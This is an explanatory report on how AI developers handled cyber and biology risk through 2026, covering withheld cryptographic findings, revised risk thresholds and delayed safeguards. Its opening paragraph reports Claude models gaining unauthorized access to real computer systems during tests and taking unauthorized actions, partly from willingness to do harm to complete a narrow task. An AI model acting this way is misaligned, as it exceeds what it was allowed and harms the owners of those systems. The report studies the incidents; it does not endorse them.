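Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cyber tests. The models were running without cyber safeguards, and a mistake in an outside company's test environment let them reach the internet. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took a series of unauthorized actions. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly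 to the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It also became less certain about how its models behave. Anthropic (2026) raised its estimate of the risk that a model acting in unintended ways would cause catastrophic harm from very low to low.

The 2025 reasons for treating cyber less cautiously were almost entirely about human attackers, and they have little bearing on a model that breaks into a company by mistake. OpenAI had anticipated this problem in its framework, which required precautions against misbehavior in large-scale internal use, but only for models rated High in cyber. Biology has no close equivalent to such a break-in yet, because a model cannot make a pathogen without people or laboratory equipment.

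### Cryptographic weaknesses and withheld methods

In July Anthropic was still publishing its models' discoveries in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two new attacks found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

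The companies handled later findings very differently from earlier ones. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact timing. They also tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to both commercial and internal models to prevent them from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

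They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies had backed the government's call to adopt those standards quickly.

This case weakens one of the better arguments for treating cyber risk less cautiously, which is that defenders can repair software quickly. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so correcting a few lines of code won't fix them, and everyone who relies on the method has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Many other organizations will be slower. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching also won't protect data that someone has already copied and stored.

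Secrecy also prevents outside cryptographers from checking the findings or working out which systems to replace first. The companies defended the research itself by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, secrecy gives people limited time, and its value depends on how many systems they replace before someone else finds the same weaknesses.

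### Biology at the end of 2026

No comparable jump in biology had led Anthropic to withhold a model by then. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and it also concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic made the same judgment about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in advance.

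Anthropic had changed the definition of CB-2 in May. Under the original definition, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help expert-backed teams. Anthropic had admitted in April that, read very literally, this already included many models, because they made such teams more productive. Under the new definition, a model has to replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic also lowered the required scale of harm from far beyond that of COVID-19 to comparable or worse. The new wording is clearer, but judgments from before and after the change are hard to compare.

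Anthropic kept tightening its biology safeguards even though its models stayed below the formal CB-2 threshold. For Opus 5.5, it also limited access to biology research abilities that could be used for good or harm. It did not do this for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model released the same month, because it judged that model much weaker at the work needed to develop new weapons.

SecureBio, which tests models' biological abilities, warned that governments could soon face a "Bio Mythos" moment. Scores on its index, which combines several biology tests, have risen with successive generations of models. SecureBio expects danger to be harder to recognize in biology than in cyber, where experts had long agreed on which milestones to watch. In biology, where harm also depends on laboratory work, the danger is more likely to grow gradually than to appear at one clear point.

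A reader of SecureBio's article asked how anyone would prove that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. This is a serious gap in the evidence, since novices with AI did not do significantly better on the core tasks in the 2025 laboratory trial. SecureBio nevertheless proposes a remedy borrowed from cyber, a national standard under which unverified users would not get advanced biological abilities by default.

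### Sound reasons or late safeguards?

The companies could say that their 2025 reasons were right until the models changed. The record of harm gives them some support, since none of the AI-assisted attacks documented between mid-2025 and early 2026 came close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm. In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he did not think the catastrophic risk from the AI systems of the day was high. But the evidence is weak because the total cost of cybercrime is poorly known.

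The change in ability is better evidence. Claude Opus 4 solved 3 of 14 hard challenges in May 2025, and Mythos Preview was finding flaws in every major operating system in April 2026. Suppose that strict cyber safeguards were worthwhile throughout this period only if the chance of danger was above 50 percent. A developer that put that chance at 10 percent for Opus 4 and 95 percent for Mythos Preview would release the first and restrict the second without changing its standard.

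This justifies releasing Opus 4 with ordinary cyber safeguards, but not failing to prepare for its successors. If safeguards take six months to build and the chance of danger will pass 50 percent within a year, the developer has to start building them while the chance is still low. Anthropic predicted in May 2025 that its models' cyber scores would keep rising. Eleven months later, it had a model it could not release generally, partly because Anthropic lacked the safeguards.

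Anthropic had no policy threshold for cyber, and by April 2026 it needed the safeguards that one might have produced. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so hard to jailbreak on biology without something like the policy. By his account, researchers prioritized the biology classifiers largely because of pressure from the policy, and many departments then had to cooperate to deploy them. He is unsure whether the result was worth all that effort.

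A threshold would not have guaranteed them. Security requests are harder to filter than biological ones. OpenAI did have a cyber threshold, and it still had to pause some of its own work when Astra turned out to be more capable than its controls allowed for. But OpenAI had been using account monitoring and identity checks for cyber since February, so it could build on a working system when it prepared Astra for release.

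On this evidence, ordinary cyber safeguards were reasonable for the models of mid-2025, but Anthropic in particular began preparing stronger ones too late. The clearest harm was delay and clumsy blocking for legitimate users. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Glasswing helped its partners, but in October Anthropic (2026) admitted the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

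At the end of November, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks because its misuse classifiers were still not good enough for more capable models, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). It also limited its employees' use of a new model while it strengthened monitoring. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said the delay could last longer if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.
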